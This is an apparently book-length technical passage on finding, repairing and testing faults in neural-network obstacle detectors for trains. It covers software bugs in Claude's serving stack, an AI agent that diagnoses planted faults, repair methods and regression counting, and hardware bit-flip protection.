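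The compiler bug had the longest history. Claude produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculated the probabilities of the next token with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for tokens that occasionally went missing. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had been hiding another bug, in a fast, approximate operation that selects the most probable tokens and that returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes.

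Anthropic's engineers had great difficulty reproducing the failure, which is normally the first step. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, or on whether debugging tools were switched on. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company's evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Because three faults produced different symptoms on different chips, the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a change made that day to how requests were distributed.

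According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company reported two resolved faults on 9 September but kept investigating. Three days later, it found that one of them had also affected another model.

Anthropic has since introduced more sensitive evaluations and runs them continuously on the live systems. It also replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which is slightly slower. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic tests of single functions. The criticism is fair, because a test that compares the fast operation with an exact one would be far more sensitive than a general evaluation of answers, though it would have had to include the right batch sizes.

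A similar case in spring 2026 arose in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automatic test because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Engineers found that the instruction was harmful when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

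A railway operator can prepare for such cases by keeping a dated record of every change to software, settings and hardware, and running the same stored frames on every type of chip after each change.

### An AI agent that looks for faults

An AI agent may be able to find faults that nobody has thought to write a check for. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted deployment faults such as inverted colours, reordered weights and swapped box coordinates in four vision models. They gave each model to an agent running on the language model Claude Opus 5.5, along with a few hundred images and permission to run the model up to 50 times. Except in the first round, the agent did not know whether the model had a fault. It had to name the cause of any fault and fix it by editing the weights.

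In 162 runs on faulty models, the agent diagnosed the fault correctly in 124, partly correctly in 25 and wrongly in 13. It restored at least 80% of the lost performance in 115 of the 124 correctly diagnosed cases and in none of the wrongly diagnosed ones, so diagnosis was harder than repair. It did not edit any of the 21 fault-free models.

The agent often relied on normalisation layers, which store the average and variance that each channel, a group of related outputs, had during training. A simple way to use these values is to calculate for each layer

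deviation = median over channels of |ln(measured variance / stored variance)|

A channel with a stored variance of 4 contributes 0.05 to its layer's deviation if the measured variance is 4.2, and 1.39 if the measured variance is 1. The first layer with an unusually large deviation is the most likely source of the fault. This method works without the original network, although Li and colleagues advise comparing with it whenever it is available.

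They also used what they had learned from the agent's solutions to write a script that checked for a list of known faults. On 48 models with those kinds of fault, the script repaired 30 and the agent 33. On 15 models with five new kinds of fault, the script repaired 4 and the agent repaired all 15. Five more checks would presumably have let the script match the agent, but someone would first have had to know about the new faults.

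The agent wrongly declared 12 faulty models healthy, all of which lacked stored values that matched their normal behaviour. When the researchers supplied such values for one type of network, the agent no longer missed any faults in that type. It also tended to stop after finding one fault. In 12 runs on models with both reordered channels and a flipped filter in another layer, it never found the flipped filter.

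The agent did worst on object detection, the task closest to the train's, where it repaired 7 of 15 models. In two cases it found nothing wrong, although the faults had lowered the detection score by 5 and 9 points. The planted faults were also cleaner than most real ones. An agent is worth trying when the usual checks find nothing, but if it finds no fault either, that is weak evidence that the detector is healthy.

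### Grouping failures to find a shared cause

If the code, settings and conversion are all correct, the cause is probably a kind of scene that the network handles badly. One missed person rarely reveals which kind, because any picture has hundreds of features. Engineers therefore look for something that many failures share. HUDD, a method that Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with heatmaps, which show how strongly each part of a layer contributed to the network's answer:

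1. Collect the images on which the network fails.
2. Make a heatmap of every layer for each image.
3. Measure how different the heatmaps of each pair of images are.
4. Join the most similar images into groups, and use the layer that gives the tightest groups.
5. Look at some images from each group and work out what they have in common.

To judge whether a feature shared by many failures caused them, engineers need to check how often it also appears in successes. They easily forget this comparison, because HUDD shows them only failures. Suppose HUDD groups 25 images of people the train's network missed, and a mast stands behind the person in 18 of them, or 72%. If 70% of the people the network detects also have a mast behind them, 72% is about what one would expect even if masts had no effect. If only 10% do, the mast may well be the cause.

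Even then, the mast may only be correlated with the real cause. For example, masts may be most common on a stretch of line where the low sun shines into the camera. To find out, the team can film dummies in the same light, with and without a mast behind them, or use software to remove the mast from the images and rerun the network.

A heatmap of a single failure deserves less trust. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular methods produce nearly the same heatmap after random numbers replace the trained weights. Such a heatmap mostly traces the edges in the image and cannot explain what the network learned. Engineers can run the same test on their own method. They can also cover the highlighted area and see whether the answer changes more than when they cover another area of the same size. Even a heatmap that passes both tests shows only which part of the image influenced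 the answer. If it highlights a vest, the network could be responding to its colour, shape or reflective stripes.

Changing one thing at a time can also mislead when a failure has two causes. Suppose a network reports a person if its score is above 0.5. A person in good conditions scores 0.9, and fog and dark clothing each lower the score by 0.45. In fog, a person in dark clothing scores 0 and the network misses them. Removing either the fog or the dark clothing raises the score only to 0.45, so the network still misses them. An engineer who checks only whether the network reports a person would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. Comparing the scores would show that each accounts for half of the loss.

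## Repairing a network and checking what the repair broke

Once engineers know what kind of scene a network handles badly, they can retrain it on more such scenes, correct it under mathematical constraints, or edit a few suspect weights. Any of these repairs can cause new failures, so they have to compare the old and repaired networks case by case.

### Retraining on selected or generated images

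HUDD, the method that groups failures by their heatmaps, also helps with retraining. Suppose one group contains people standing in front of masts, and checks have confirmed that the masts cause the failures. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes a repair that would work like this on the train:

1. Collect a large pool of unlabelled frames, say 200,000 from recent journeys.
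2. Run the network on them and make their heatmaps.
3. Select the frames whose heatmaps are closest to those of the failure group.
4. Have people label only the selected frames.
5. Add these frames to the training data and retrain the network.

At a minute per frame, labelling the whole pool would take more than 3,300 hours, while labelling 500 selected frames would take a little over eight. The team should include the original training data when retraining, because *DeepPatch* warns that retraining on corrupted images alone may significantly reduce accuracy on clean ones.

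If the pool contains too few suitable frames, engineers can generate them. A method called DeepRepair learns the visual style of the failing images, such as haze, and applies it to ordinary training images before further training. The old labels still apply as long as the new style doesn't hide the obstacle.

### Adding a patch under constraints

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) introduces REASSURE, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network. In a ReLU network, all inputs that activate the same neurons form a region where the network computes a linear function. REASSURE relies on this property, because engineers can correct that linear function exactly.

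Fu and Li's example network has two inputs between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

Suppose y must not exceed 2. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. The repair has four steps:

1. Find the region that contains the failing input. Here both ReLUs are on, so y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1.
2. Find the smallest linear correction p that brings the whole region within the limit. One solution is p = −(x₁ + x₂)/2, which lowers the worst point, (1, 1), from 3 to 2.
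3. Build a support network g that outputs 1 inside the region and drops to 0 just outside it.
4. Add the patch ReLU(p + g − 1) − ReLU(−p + g − 1) to the output.

Inside the region, g is 1 and the patch equals p, so y at (0.9, 0.9) falls to 1.7. Where g is 0, neither ReLU has a positive input, so the patch adds nothing.

Fu and Li's full rule also requires y to be at least 0, but the correction printed in their paper violates this limit. At (0.2, 0.4), it lowers y from 0 to −0.3. The method can handle both limits, but this error shows why a team should run a separate verifier on the repaired network.

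### Editing suspect weights

Arachne changes a small number of existing weights without retraining. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, describe two stages, finding the weights and then searching for better values:

1. Collect inputs on which the network fails and inputs on which it succeeds.
2. For each weight, measure how strongly it affects the loss and how strongly it affects the output, separately for failures and successes.
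3. Divide each value for failures by one plus the value for successes. A weight that scores 6 on failures and 1 on successes gets 6/2, or 3, while one that scores 8 and 7 gets only 8/8, or 1.
4. Keep every weight that no other weight beats on both measures. This usually leaves fewer than 30.
5. Create 100 candidate sets of new values for these weights. Combine candidates to make new ones, and keep a new one if it is at least as good as the one it would replace. Repeat for up to 100 rounds.

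The search rates each candidate with this formula:

fitness = sum of scores on old successes + α × sum of scores on old failures

An input scores 1 if the network gets it right and 1/(1 + loss) if it gets it wrong. The weight on fixing old failures, α, is 10 by default. Suppose every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and therefore scores 0.5. Fixing one old failure adds 10 × 0.5, or 5, to the fitness, and breaking nine old successes subtracts 9 × 0.5, or 4.5. The search would therefore prefer a patch that does both to leaving the network unchanged. With a smaller α, the search keeps more of the old successes but fixes fewer failures.

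### Counting what a repair broke

A negative flip is a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong, also known as a regression fault. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the measure that later studies use:

negative flip rate = negative flips / all test cases

Suppose an old network fails 200 of 10,000 tests, and a repair fixes 120 of these failures but causes 90 new ones on tests the old network passed. The new network fails 200 − 120 + 90 = 170 tests, so accuracy rises from 98.0% to 98.3%. The negative flip rate is 90/10,000, or 0.9%, which is three times the 0.3-point gain in accuracy.

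*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the negative flip rate by the new network's error rate. Here that gives 0.9/1.7, or 53%, so more than half of the remaining failures are new. The improvement is also uncertain, because if the repair had no overall effect, chance would still split the 210 changed results at least as unevenly as 120 to 90 about 4% of the time.

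New failures can do more harm than old ones because people and equipment may have adapted to the old ones. A doctor may know which scans the old network gets wrong, and a railway may have lowered the speed limit where its detector was weak. Failures also differ in severity. If the 120 repaired cases were false alarms about bags beside the track and the 90 new failures are missed people, the repair has made the train more dangerous.

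A network can also lose robustness in individual cases while its accuracy holds. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these cases robustness negative flips.

### Sixteen repair methods compared

Developers' own tests often overstate how well repair methods work, because some developers used test data for the repair or chose the best repaired network by its test score. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), written for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, used three separate sets of images for each method: one to repair the network, one to choose the best version and one to calculate the final score.

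The study covered 16 methods and five image classifiers, from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to a 249-layer network for ImageNet. The other three classified faces and two collections of small photographs. These are the average results, with accuracy changes relative to the original accuracy:

| Level of repair | Methods | Change in accuracy | Old failures fixed | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
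| Whole model | 6 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 2 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | 8 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

The averages are not strictly comparable, because many methods did not work on every network. The layer-level row averages only six combinations of a method and a network. On the ImageNet network, 7 of the 16 methods, including both layer-level ones, produced nothing usable. Three lowered accuracy by more than 10%, one ran out of memory, and three could not handle the network's structure or lacked the earlier versions they needed.

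Success on small networks did not reliably predict success on large ones. Apricot, which adjusts weights using networks trained on parts of the data, fixed over 70% of the digit classifier's failures but was one of the three methods that ruined the ImageNet network. Arachne fixed only about 0.3% of failures on ImageNet. In Sohn and colleagues' own tests, its patches fixed 61.3% of unseen failures on average, but those tests used smaller networks and targeted particular confusions between two classes.

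Of the 63 combinations that produced a usable network, only 11 fixed more than 5% of the old failures without reducing accuracy. Ten of these were model-level repairs. Methods that changed the network more tended to fix more failures but also break more correct cases. GenMuNN, a conservative neuron-level method, neither fixed failures nor broke correct cases on four of the five networks.

HUDD was among the best methods for accuracy. On one dataset of small photographs, it raised accuracy by about 5% but caused new failures on 6.59% of the test images. It also made networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples in every test. Editable Training, which changes the training objective, never reduced robustness to attack, but it produced usable networks in only two of five cases.

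The repairs usually had little effect on fairness, with some large exceptions. On the face classifier, the layer-level method 3M-DNN increased a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44%, while the neuron-level method INNER reduced it by 34%.

Developers of newer methods still describe small losses of accuracy as unimportant. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) call their method's typical loss of less than 2% negligible. A loss of that size may be acceptable when removing a hidden backdoor from an image classifier, but on the train, even one extra miss in a hundred encounters would be a hundred times the whole failure target.

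For a camera-based detector, the comparison favours retraining on well-chosen data, then searching carefully for negative flips. Combining the old and repaired networks can reduce these flips. You and colleagues averaged the two networks' confidence scores, one of several methods they tried, and found fewer regression faults while accuracy stayed fairly high. However, the train would then have to run both networks on every frame.

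### What a provable repair guarantees

A provable repair guarantees correct outputs for a stated list of inputs or for every input in a stated region. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) offers the guarantee for regions, which covers infinitely many inputs. Neither guarantee necessarily covers inputs outside the list or region.

Fu and Li measured the side effects of repair on a simplified relative of ACAS Xu. In 87 regions, the network violated a rule that it should advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They compared REASSURE with PRDNN, a provable method that changes a single layer, and both methods repaired every region they were given. They also checked 79 regions where the network had correctly advised "strong left" for intruders from the right. REASSURE broke none of these. When PRDNN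 changed the last layer to repair 20 or more regions, it broke 66% of the 79, and overall accuracy fell from about 98% to 70.5%. Changing the first layer did less damage, but accuracy still fell to between 83% and 90%.

REASSURE's precision is less useful for camera images, because the next frame of the same person may lie in a region the patch does not cover. Engineers can attach the patch to a later layer, where similar images have similar activations, but they then lose the guarantee that distant images stay unaffected. With such a patch, Fu and Li fixed 50 misclassified photographs, but accuracy on other photographs fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

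Constraints can also protect a list of cases that the network already gets right. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one layer in each of four text classifiers. For each classifier, they listed about 50 or 100 failures to fix and 200 or 800 correct cases to preserve. The repaired classifiers got every listed case right. On other cases that each classifier had got right before the repair, accuracy fell from 100% to between 83.8% and 92.7%. Without the list of cases to preserve, accuracy on these other cases fell almost to zero.

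The repairs also fixed some unlisted failures. One classifier's accuracy on separate adversarial texts rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. But the proof covers only the listed cases, so the repaired network still has to be tested on new ones. The proof also has the same limits as robustness proofs, such as wrong labels and 8-bit conversion.

Provable repair is therefore most useful for networks with written rules, like ACAS Xu. For the train's detector, engineers would usually prove only that it now recognises people in particular frames.

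### A release check for a repaired network

Before the repair, the team should decide which new failures it will tolerate and set aside test cases that nobody will use for repairing or choosing between versions. It can then check the repaired network in this order:

1. Convert the network to the form that will run on the train, and use this version for all the tests below.
2. Test it on the original failures and on new examples of the same kind. If it passes only the original ones, it has probably memorised them.
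3. Run the old and new networks on the same cases. Count the flips in both directions for each condition, such as snow or curves, and look at every case in which the new network misses a person the old one detected.
4. Repeat the tests for fog, blur, failed sensors and processing time, and the adversarial tests if attackers could reach the camera data.
5. Rerun any proofs, because they applied to the old weights.
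6. Test the failure target again on fresh encounters.
7. Keep the old version ready to reinstall, unless the failure that prompted the repair makes it too dangerous to use.

If the third step finds no new misses in 1,000 encounters, the team can conclude from the 3/n rule only that the rate of new misses is below 0.3%. That limit is 30 times the train's entire allowance, so the team still needs the full 30,000 encounters in the sixth step.

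### When to leave the network alone

A rule outside the network is often the better fix when engineers can describe the dangerous condition precisely and detect it without the network. For example, if a camera freezes, software can detect the freeze and brake, but retraining the network cannot help. A rule can also be a quick temporary fix. If the network misses people on one stretch of line when the sun is low, the operator can lower the speed limit there at those times while the team collects new images.

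Such rules leave the weights unchanged, so the earlier tests of the network remain valid, and engineers can check the rule itself line by line. They still need to test the whole system, since a rule can override correct answers.

A filter can similarly withhold doubtful answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a filter for a model that answers questions about images. It can only replace an answer with a refusal, and its developers set its threshold according to how many correct answers would be lost. On the train, a similar filter could change "clear track" to "unsure", and the train would slow down. Suppose it does this for 300 of 10,000 frames, and "clear track" was right for 260 of them and wrong for 40. The train would slow down unnecessarily for the 260 frames, or 2.6% of the total, but it would also slow down for the 40 frames in which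 the network had missed a person.

Filters and rules are less suitable when the failures have no simple outward sign. A rule that picks out every person the network overlooked would itself have to recognise people, so the team would need a second detector or a better network. Rules can also be dangerous, like the one that delayed braking by one second in Uber's test car.

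## Measuring and reducing the effect of hardware faults on a single device

A repaired and fully tested network can still give wrong answers if the chip that runs it alters a stored weight or miscalculates a sum. Engineers deliberately cause such faults to measure how often they change the network's output, then protect the parts of the chip where a fault does the most harm.

### Flipped bits, stuck bits and slow transistors

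A particle that passes through a chip leaves a trail of electric charge. In a memory cell, the charge can flip a stored bit, which stays wrong until something writes to the cell again. In an arithmetic unit, the charge causes a brief false signal, which matters only if the circuit saves its result at that moment. On the train, a wrong sum therefore usually affects only one frame, while a flipped weight affects every frame until the software reloads the weights.

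Such flips are far more common in space than on the ground. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day in low Earth orbit, 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ in the much higher geostationary orbit, and up to 10⁻² there during an extreme solar event. At these rates, a network with 25 million 8-bit weights (200 million bits) would have about one flip every ten days in low orbit, one a day in geostationary orbit, and up to two million a day during such an event. A strike can also open a current path that destroys the chip, and the accumulated radiation dose degrades it over the whole mission (*AI Infrastructure in Space*, 2026).

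A permanent fault can fix a bit at 0 or 1, so reloading the weights doesn't help. If the defect is in an arithmetic unit, it can affect many neurons in every frame, because the chip uses the same unit again and again. (In a data centre, just finding the defective chip among thousands is a problem of its own.)

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, set growing shares of a small digit classifier's weights to zero. Adversarially trained networks lost accuracy sooner than ordinary ones, which is another drawback of adversarial training. With 40% of the weights stuck at zero, the adversarially trained network averaged 70% accuracy over five runs, but the standard deviation was 31 percentage points, so which weights were stuck evidently mattered as much as how many.

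Ageing makes transistors switch more slowly. If a signal arrives after the clock tick, the circuit stores a wrong value, most often in the high-order bits, where an error is largest. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026) simulated a chip built around a four-layer digit classifier and clocked with no safety margin. Accuracy dropped by 30% at an ageing level of 30% and by up to 70% at a level of 35%, where 100% is the worst-case ageing. The same ageing has a larger effect at lower voltage, so a chip that lowers its voltage to save power can start to make errors within hours.

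The simplest remedy is to slow the clock. Lengthening each cycle from 0.185 to 0.190 nanoseconds, about 3%, kept accuracy stable until almost the end of the chip's life. Sarmadi and colleagues also trained the network with noise added to its activations, which helped at every ageing level they tested. Training with noise is worthwhile for chips that have to run as fast as possible. The train's chip has 100 milliseconds to process each frame, so it can easily run with a 3% slower clock.

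### One flipped bit in three places

The harm from a flipped bit depends on the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits:

value = ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 stored as a 32-bit float has an exponent field of 126 and a fraction field of zero. Flipping the top exponent bit, which is worth 128, raises the exponent field to 254 and the weight to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by only 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

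| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| One of the next six exponent bits | between 0.125 and almost zero |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

Only one of the 32 possible flips is catastrophic for this weight. The effect of a flip also depends on the original value. Numbers between −2 and 2 have a 0 in the top exponent bit, so flipping it makes them enormous, infinite or undefined. The number 3 has a 1 there, so the same flip reduces it almost to zero.

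An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so flipping one bit changes it by at most 128 steps. If a step is worth 0.01, the weight 0.5 is stored as 50, and the worst flip turns it into −78, or −0.78. The sign is wrong, but the size is still ordinary for a weight, and the neuron's other inputs may outweigh the error. Converting to 8-bit numbers can change close decisions, as Rane found, but it also removes the most destructive flips.

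Most 8-bit networks still have a weak point, the scale that sets the value of a step. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) note in *From Arithmetic to Logic* that all the weights in a layer usually share one scale, which the chip stores as a floating-point number. A flip in the scale's exponent can ruin the whole layer. In a layer with a million weights, the 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset make up only 40 of about eight million bits, so about one random flip in 200,000 hits them. Engineers should still store extra copies of these 40 bits, since the copies take almost no memory.

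Bacellar and colleagues also favour fewer bits per weight. However, their formula for integers measures errors in steps, and each step is 16 times larger if a 4-bit weight covers the same range as an 8-bit one. The expected squared error is then almost the same, because the top bit is worth half the range in both formats. The formula therefore gives a good reason to move from floating point to integers, but not to shorten the integers further.

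### Injecting faults

Fault injection measures how often a hardware fault changes the network's output:

1. Decide which faults to study, such as single flips in the weights.
2. Run the network without a fault and save its outputs.
3. Pick a location, a bit and a moment at random.
4. Cause the fault and run the network on the same input.
5. Record whether the output stayed the same, the output changed, the device hung or a safeguard caught the fault.
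6. Restore the original state and repeat.

In 2024, Meta introduced the parameter vulnerability factor, which is the probability that corrupting a particular weight, or a weight in a particular group, leads to a wrong output. In a recommendation network, it was 0.4% for a single bit flip in the layers nearest the output. With 128 flips, it was 40% in those layers and 10% in the layers nearest the input. Errors near the input pass through more layers that can cancel them. Engineers can use such figures to put the most vulnerable weights in the best-protected memory.

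They can cause the faults in four ways:

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | a program flips bits in weights or activations | fast, and needs no special chip | leaves out the chip's control circuits |
| Circuit simulation | a simulator flips bits and signals in the chip's design | shows how a fault spreads | slow, and needs the design |
| Particle beam | protons or neutrons strike a working device | real faults in every exposed part | expensive, and rarely shows where a fault began |
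| Electromagnetic pulse | a small coil beside the chip disturbs its wiring | cheap, and easy to aim | cannot predict the failure rate in service |

In a beam test, the beam can also disable the equipment that reports the results. The neutron test in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) therefore used three copies of the control circuits so that the board could keep communicating. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline* (2025) uses circuit simulation instead, because a beam test shows little about how faults spread inside the chip.

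### How many injections

If a share p of all possible faults changes the output, the share measured in n random injections has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value. Setting this distance equal to the margin of error e gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The true share is unknown, so testers use p = 0.5, which gives the largest number of injections, n. For a margin of error of 1% at 95% confidence, n is 3.84 × 0.25/0.0001, or about 9,600. The number of possible faults has little effect on n as long as it is much larger than n.

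Engineers usually want a separate figure for each layer and bit position, to know what to protect. With 20 layers and 32 bits, 640 separate campaigns would take over six million injections. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduce this number by using the fact that the same flip does different things to different values:

1. Record how often each value occurs in each layer.
2. For each layer and bit, divide the values into ranges within which the flip has a similar effect on the number.
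3. Assign more injections to ranges that are common and whose effect is hard to predict.
4. Inject the faults and measure the share of changed answers in each range.
5. Average these shares, weighting each range by how often its values occur.

Suppose 90% of a layer's activations are below 2 and the rest are above, and that flipping the top exponent bit changes the network's answer for 60% of the small values and 5% of the large ones. The layer's overall rate of changed answers for this bit is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5%, or 54.5%. An unweighted average of the two percentages would give 32.5%.

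For faults in activations, TreeFI needed 44.9 times fewer injections on average than an established statistical method with the same target, a 1% margin of error at 99% confidence. On a small image classifier, TreeFI reduced the number of injections from 740,354 to 34,934 and the computing time from over seven hours to 28 minutes. Bires and colleagues also injected every possible activation fault into this classifier, and TreeFI's estimates were within the 1% margin. For faults in weights, which vary less, TreeFI needed 11.2 times fewer injections on average.

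The savings depend on predicting which ranges need more injections, and poor settings can make the estimates inaccurate. Of 88 combinations of settings, 28 missed the 1% target. Bires and colleagues recommend moderate settings, all of which met the target. They tested only single-bit flips in 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the saving for an 8-bit network is unknown.

A 1% margin is good enough for comparing layers but much too coarse for the train's failure target. Suppose a weight bit flips once in 10,000 hours, and the team allows such flips to cause one missed obstacle in 100 million hours, a tenth of the hazard rate. The team can then tolerate a miss from at most one flip in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, the team would need 30,000 random injections without a miss, each tested on encounters with obstacles.

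### Where software injection misleads

Injecting faults through software can exaggerate the danger of hardware faults, because flipping a bit directly in a result leaves out the faults that would have disappeared inside the chip. When Tedeschi and colleagues injected 100,000 faults into a detailed simulation of an unprotected accelerator, a chip for neural-network arithmetic, only 6.5% to 7.6% led to a wrong result.

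Injecting faults in software can also miss the worst faults, because it flips bits in weights and activations but doesn't touch the circuits that control the calculation. In the simulation by Tedeschi and colleagues, faults in those circuits produced wrong results more often than they made the chip hang, which is easy to notice. For example, a corrupted counter could end a loop early, so that the chip skipped part of the calculation and carried on.

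In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) aimed a proton beam at a commercial circuit board while it repeatedly classified ten photographs. In one block of 100 images, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the photographs showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the program reported no error, the memory had passed its test before the block, and the power readings were normal. On the train, 39 wrong frames would last 3.9 seconds, and the train would travel 108 metres in that time.

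The 39 wrong answers count as one event, since they came from one corrupted state. The corruption might have lasted longer if the program had not reloaded the accelerator after every 100 images. The next block failed to finish, so the reload may not have removed the fault. The beam also caused a second, smaller corruption and seven interruptions. Recovering from the interruptions required anything from restarting a program to switching the power off and on.

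Physicists compare such results by dividing the number of events by the number of particles per square centimetre. All seven interruptions happened under a wide beam that delivered 1.93 × 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre while the board was working, so the result is 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. Multiplying this figure by the number of similar particles per square centimetre in service gives the expected number of interruptions. With only seven events, the true figure could be less than half or more than twice this estimate.

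No events occurred under a narrower beam aimed mainly at the processor. Memon and colleagues do not conclude from this that the separate memory chip was responsible, because the wide-beam runs also came later, when the board had already absorbed more radiation.

Electromagnetic pulses can cause the same kind of lasting corruption. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) applied single pulses to a small plug-in accelerator running three image classifiers. At one sensitive spot, 18% to 31% of pulses cut accuracy from over 70% to below 5%, and accuracy stayed that low until they reloaded the network. In 12 of the 22 cases they examined closely, the device gave the same answer for every image. Pulses to an idle device with a network already loaded did similar damage, so checking the weights only when loading them is not enough.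 These percentages are not estimates of the failure rate in service, because the researchers chose the spot for its sensitivity and tested only one device.

Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly running the network on a reference image with a known answer and reloading the network if its answer is wrong. Reloading restored accuracy every time in their tests. Two reference images with different right answers would catch any device that is stuck on one answer. If the device ran both every second, the train would travel at most about 28 metres before the test detected such a fault. Smaller corruptions could go undetected if they did not change the network's answers on the reference images.

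### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits. Each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. If a single bit flips, the combination of check bits that no longer match identifies it, so the memory can correct it. The memory can detect and report two flips in the same word (the 64 data bits and their check bits), but it cannot correct them.

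One particle can flip several neighbouring bits, so designers often spread neighbouring cells over different words so that each word contains only one flip. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) simulated this layout with error-correcting memory, assuming that a third of strikes flip more than one bit. They used small 8-bit networks that predict quantities such as house prices. Error-correcting memory roughly halved the extra prediction error when at most 1% of the bits were corrupt, but made almost no difference over a range that extended to nearly total corruption.

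The result for light damage is much more relevant to most devices. Ma and Bloom's tests start at about one corrupt bit in 10,000. Unprotected memory would take about 550 years to reach that level at the rate for low Earth orbit, but only about 14 minutes at the peak of an extreme solar event in geostationary orbit. A device that regularly rewrites its weights from a protected copy will normally stay well within the range where error correction works. However, many cheap devices lack error correction, including the board that Memon and colleagues tested.

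### Clipping

Range restriction, or clipping, limits the damage from a flipped bit. Engineers run the network on ordinary inputs, record the highest and lowest activations in each layer, and make the deployed network clip anything outside that range. If a neuron normally outputs at most 10 and a flipped exponent bit drives it to 10³⁸, the next layer receives 10. Tedeschi and colleagues describe two such methods, Ranger and FT-ClipAct. The recorded range has to cover activations from unusual scenes, because clipping a correct but rare value causes an error even when there is no fault.

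The comparison takes much less computation than repeating the calculation, but it helps only against values outside the normal range. In Ma and Bloom's 8-bit networks, the extra error was typically 99% to 100% as large with clipping as without it. Such networks rarely produce the enormous values that clipping removes. The train's detector would probably use 8-bit numbers too, so clipping would presumably help it little.

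More elaborate checks use the whole distribution of activations. Meta reports that its method, Dr. DNA, detected 95% of silent data corruptions on average across ten networks and added less than 2.5% to processing time.

### Checksums

A checksum can detect a wrong result even if its size is normal. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices of weights by lists of activations. Take a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the activations (5, 6). The outputs are

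1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

Adding the matrix's two rows gives a checksum row of (4, 6), and multiplying that row by the input (5, 6) gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. The outputs must add up to the same number, and 17 + 39 is 56. If a flipped bit turns 39 into 7, the outputs add up to 24 and the chip detects the error.

With several sets of activations, the chip can also find and correct a single error. Suppose the second set is (7, 8), which should give the outputs 23 and 53, but the chip computes 37 instead of 53. The sum of that set's outputs is then 16 too low. A similar check across both sets shows that the second row of outputs is also 16 too low. The error must be in the second output of the second set, and adding 16 restores it to 53.

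For a matrix with 1,000 rows, adding a checksum row increases the number of multiplications by only 0.1%. Engineers should calculate the checksum row from the original weights and store it in protected memory. If the chip calculated it from weights that were already corrupt, the sums would agree despite the fault. Integer sums must match exactly, but floating-point sums need a tolerance for rounding, so small errors can go undetected.

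The check must run before the activation function, because the sums no longer match once a ReLU has replaced negative values with zero. It also covers only matrix products. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a network in which these took about 67% of the processing time, so the operations that took up the remaining third would need other protection.

### Doing the calculation again

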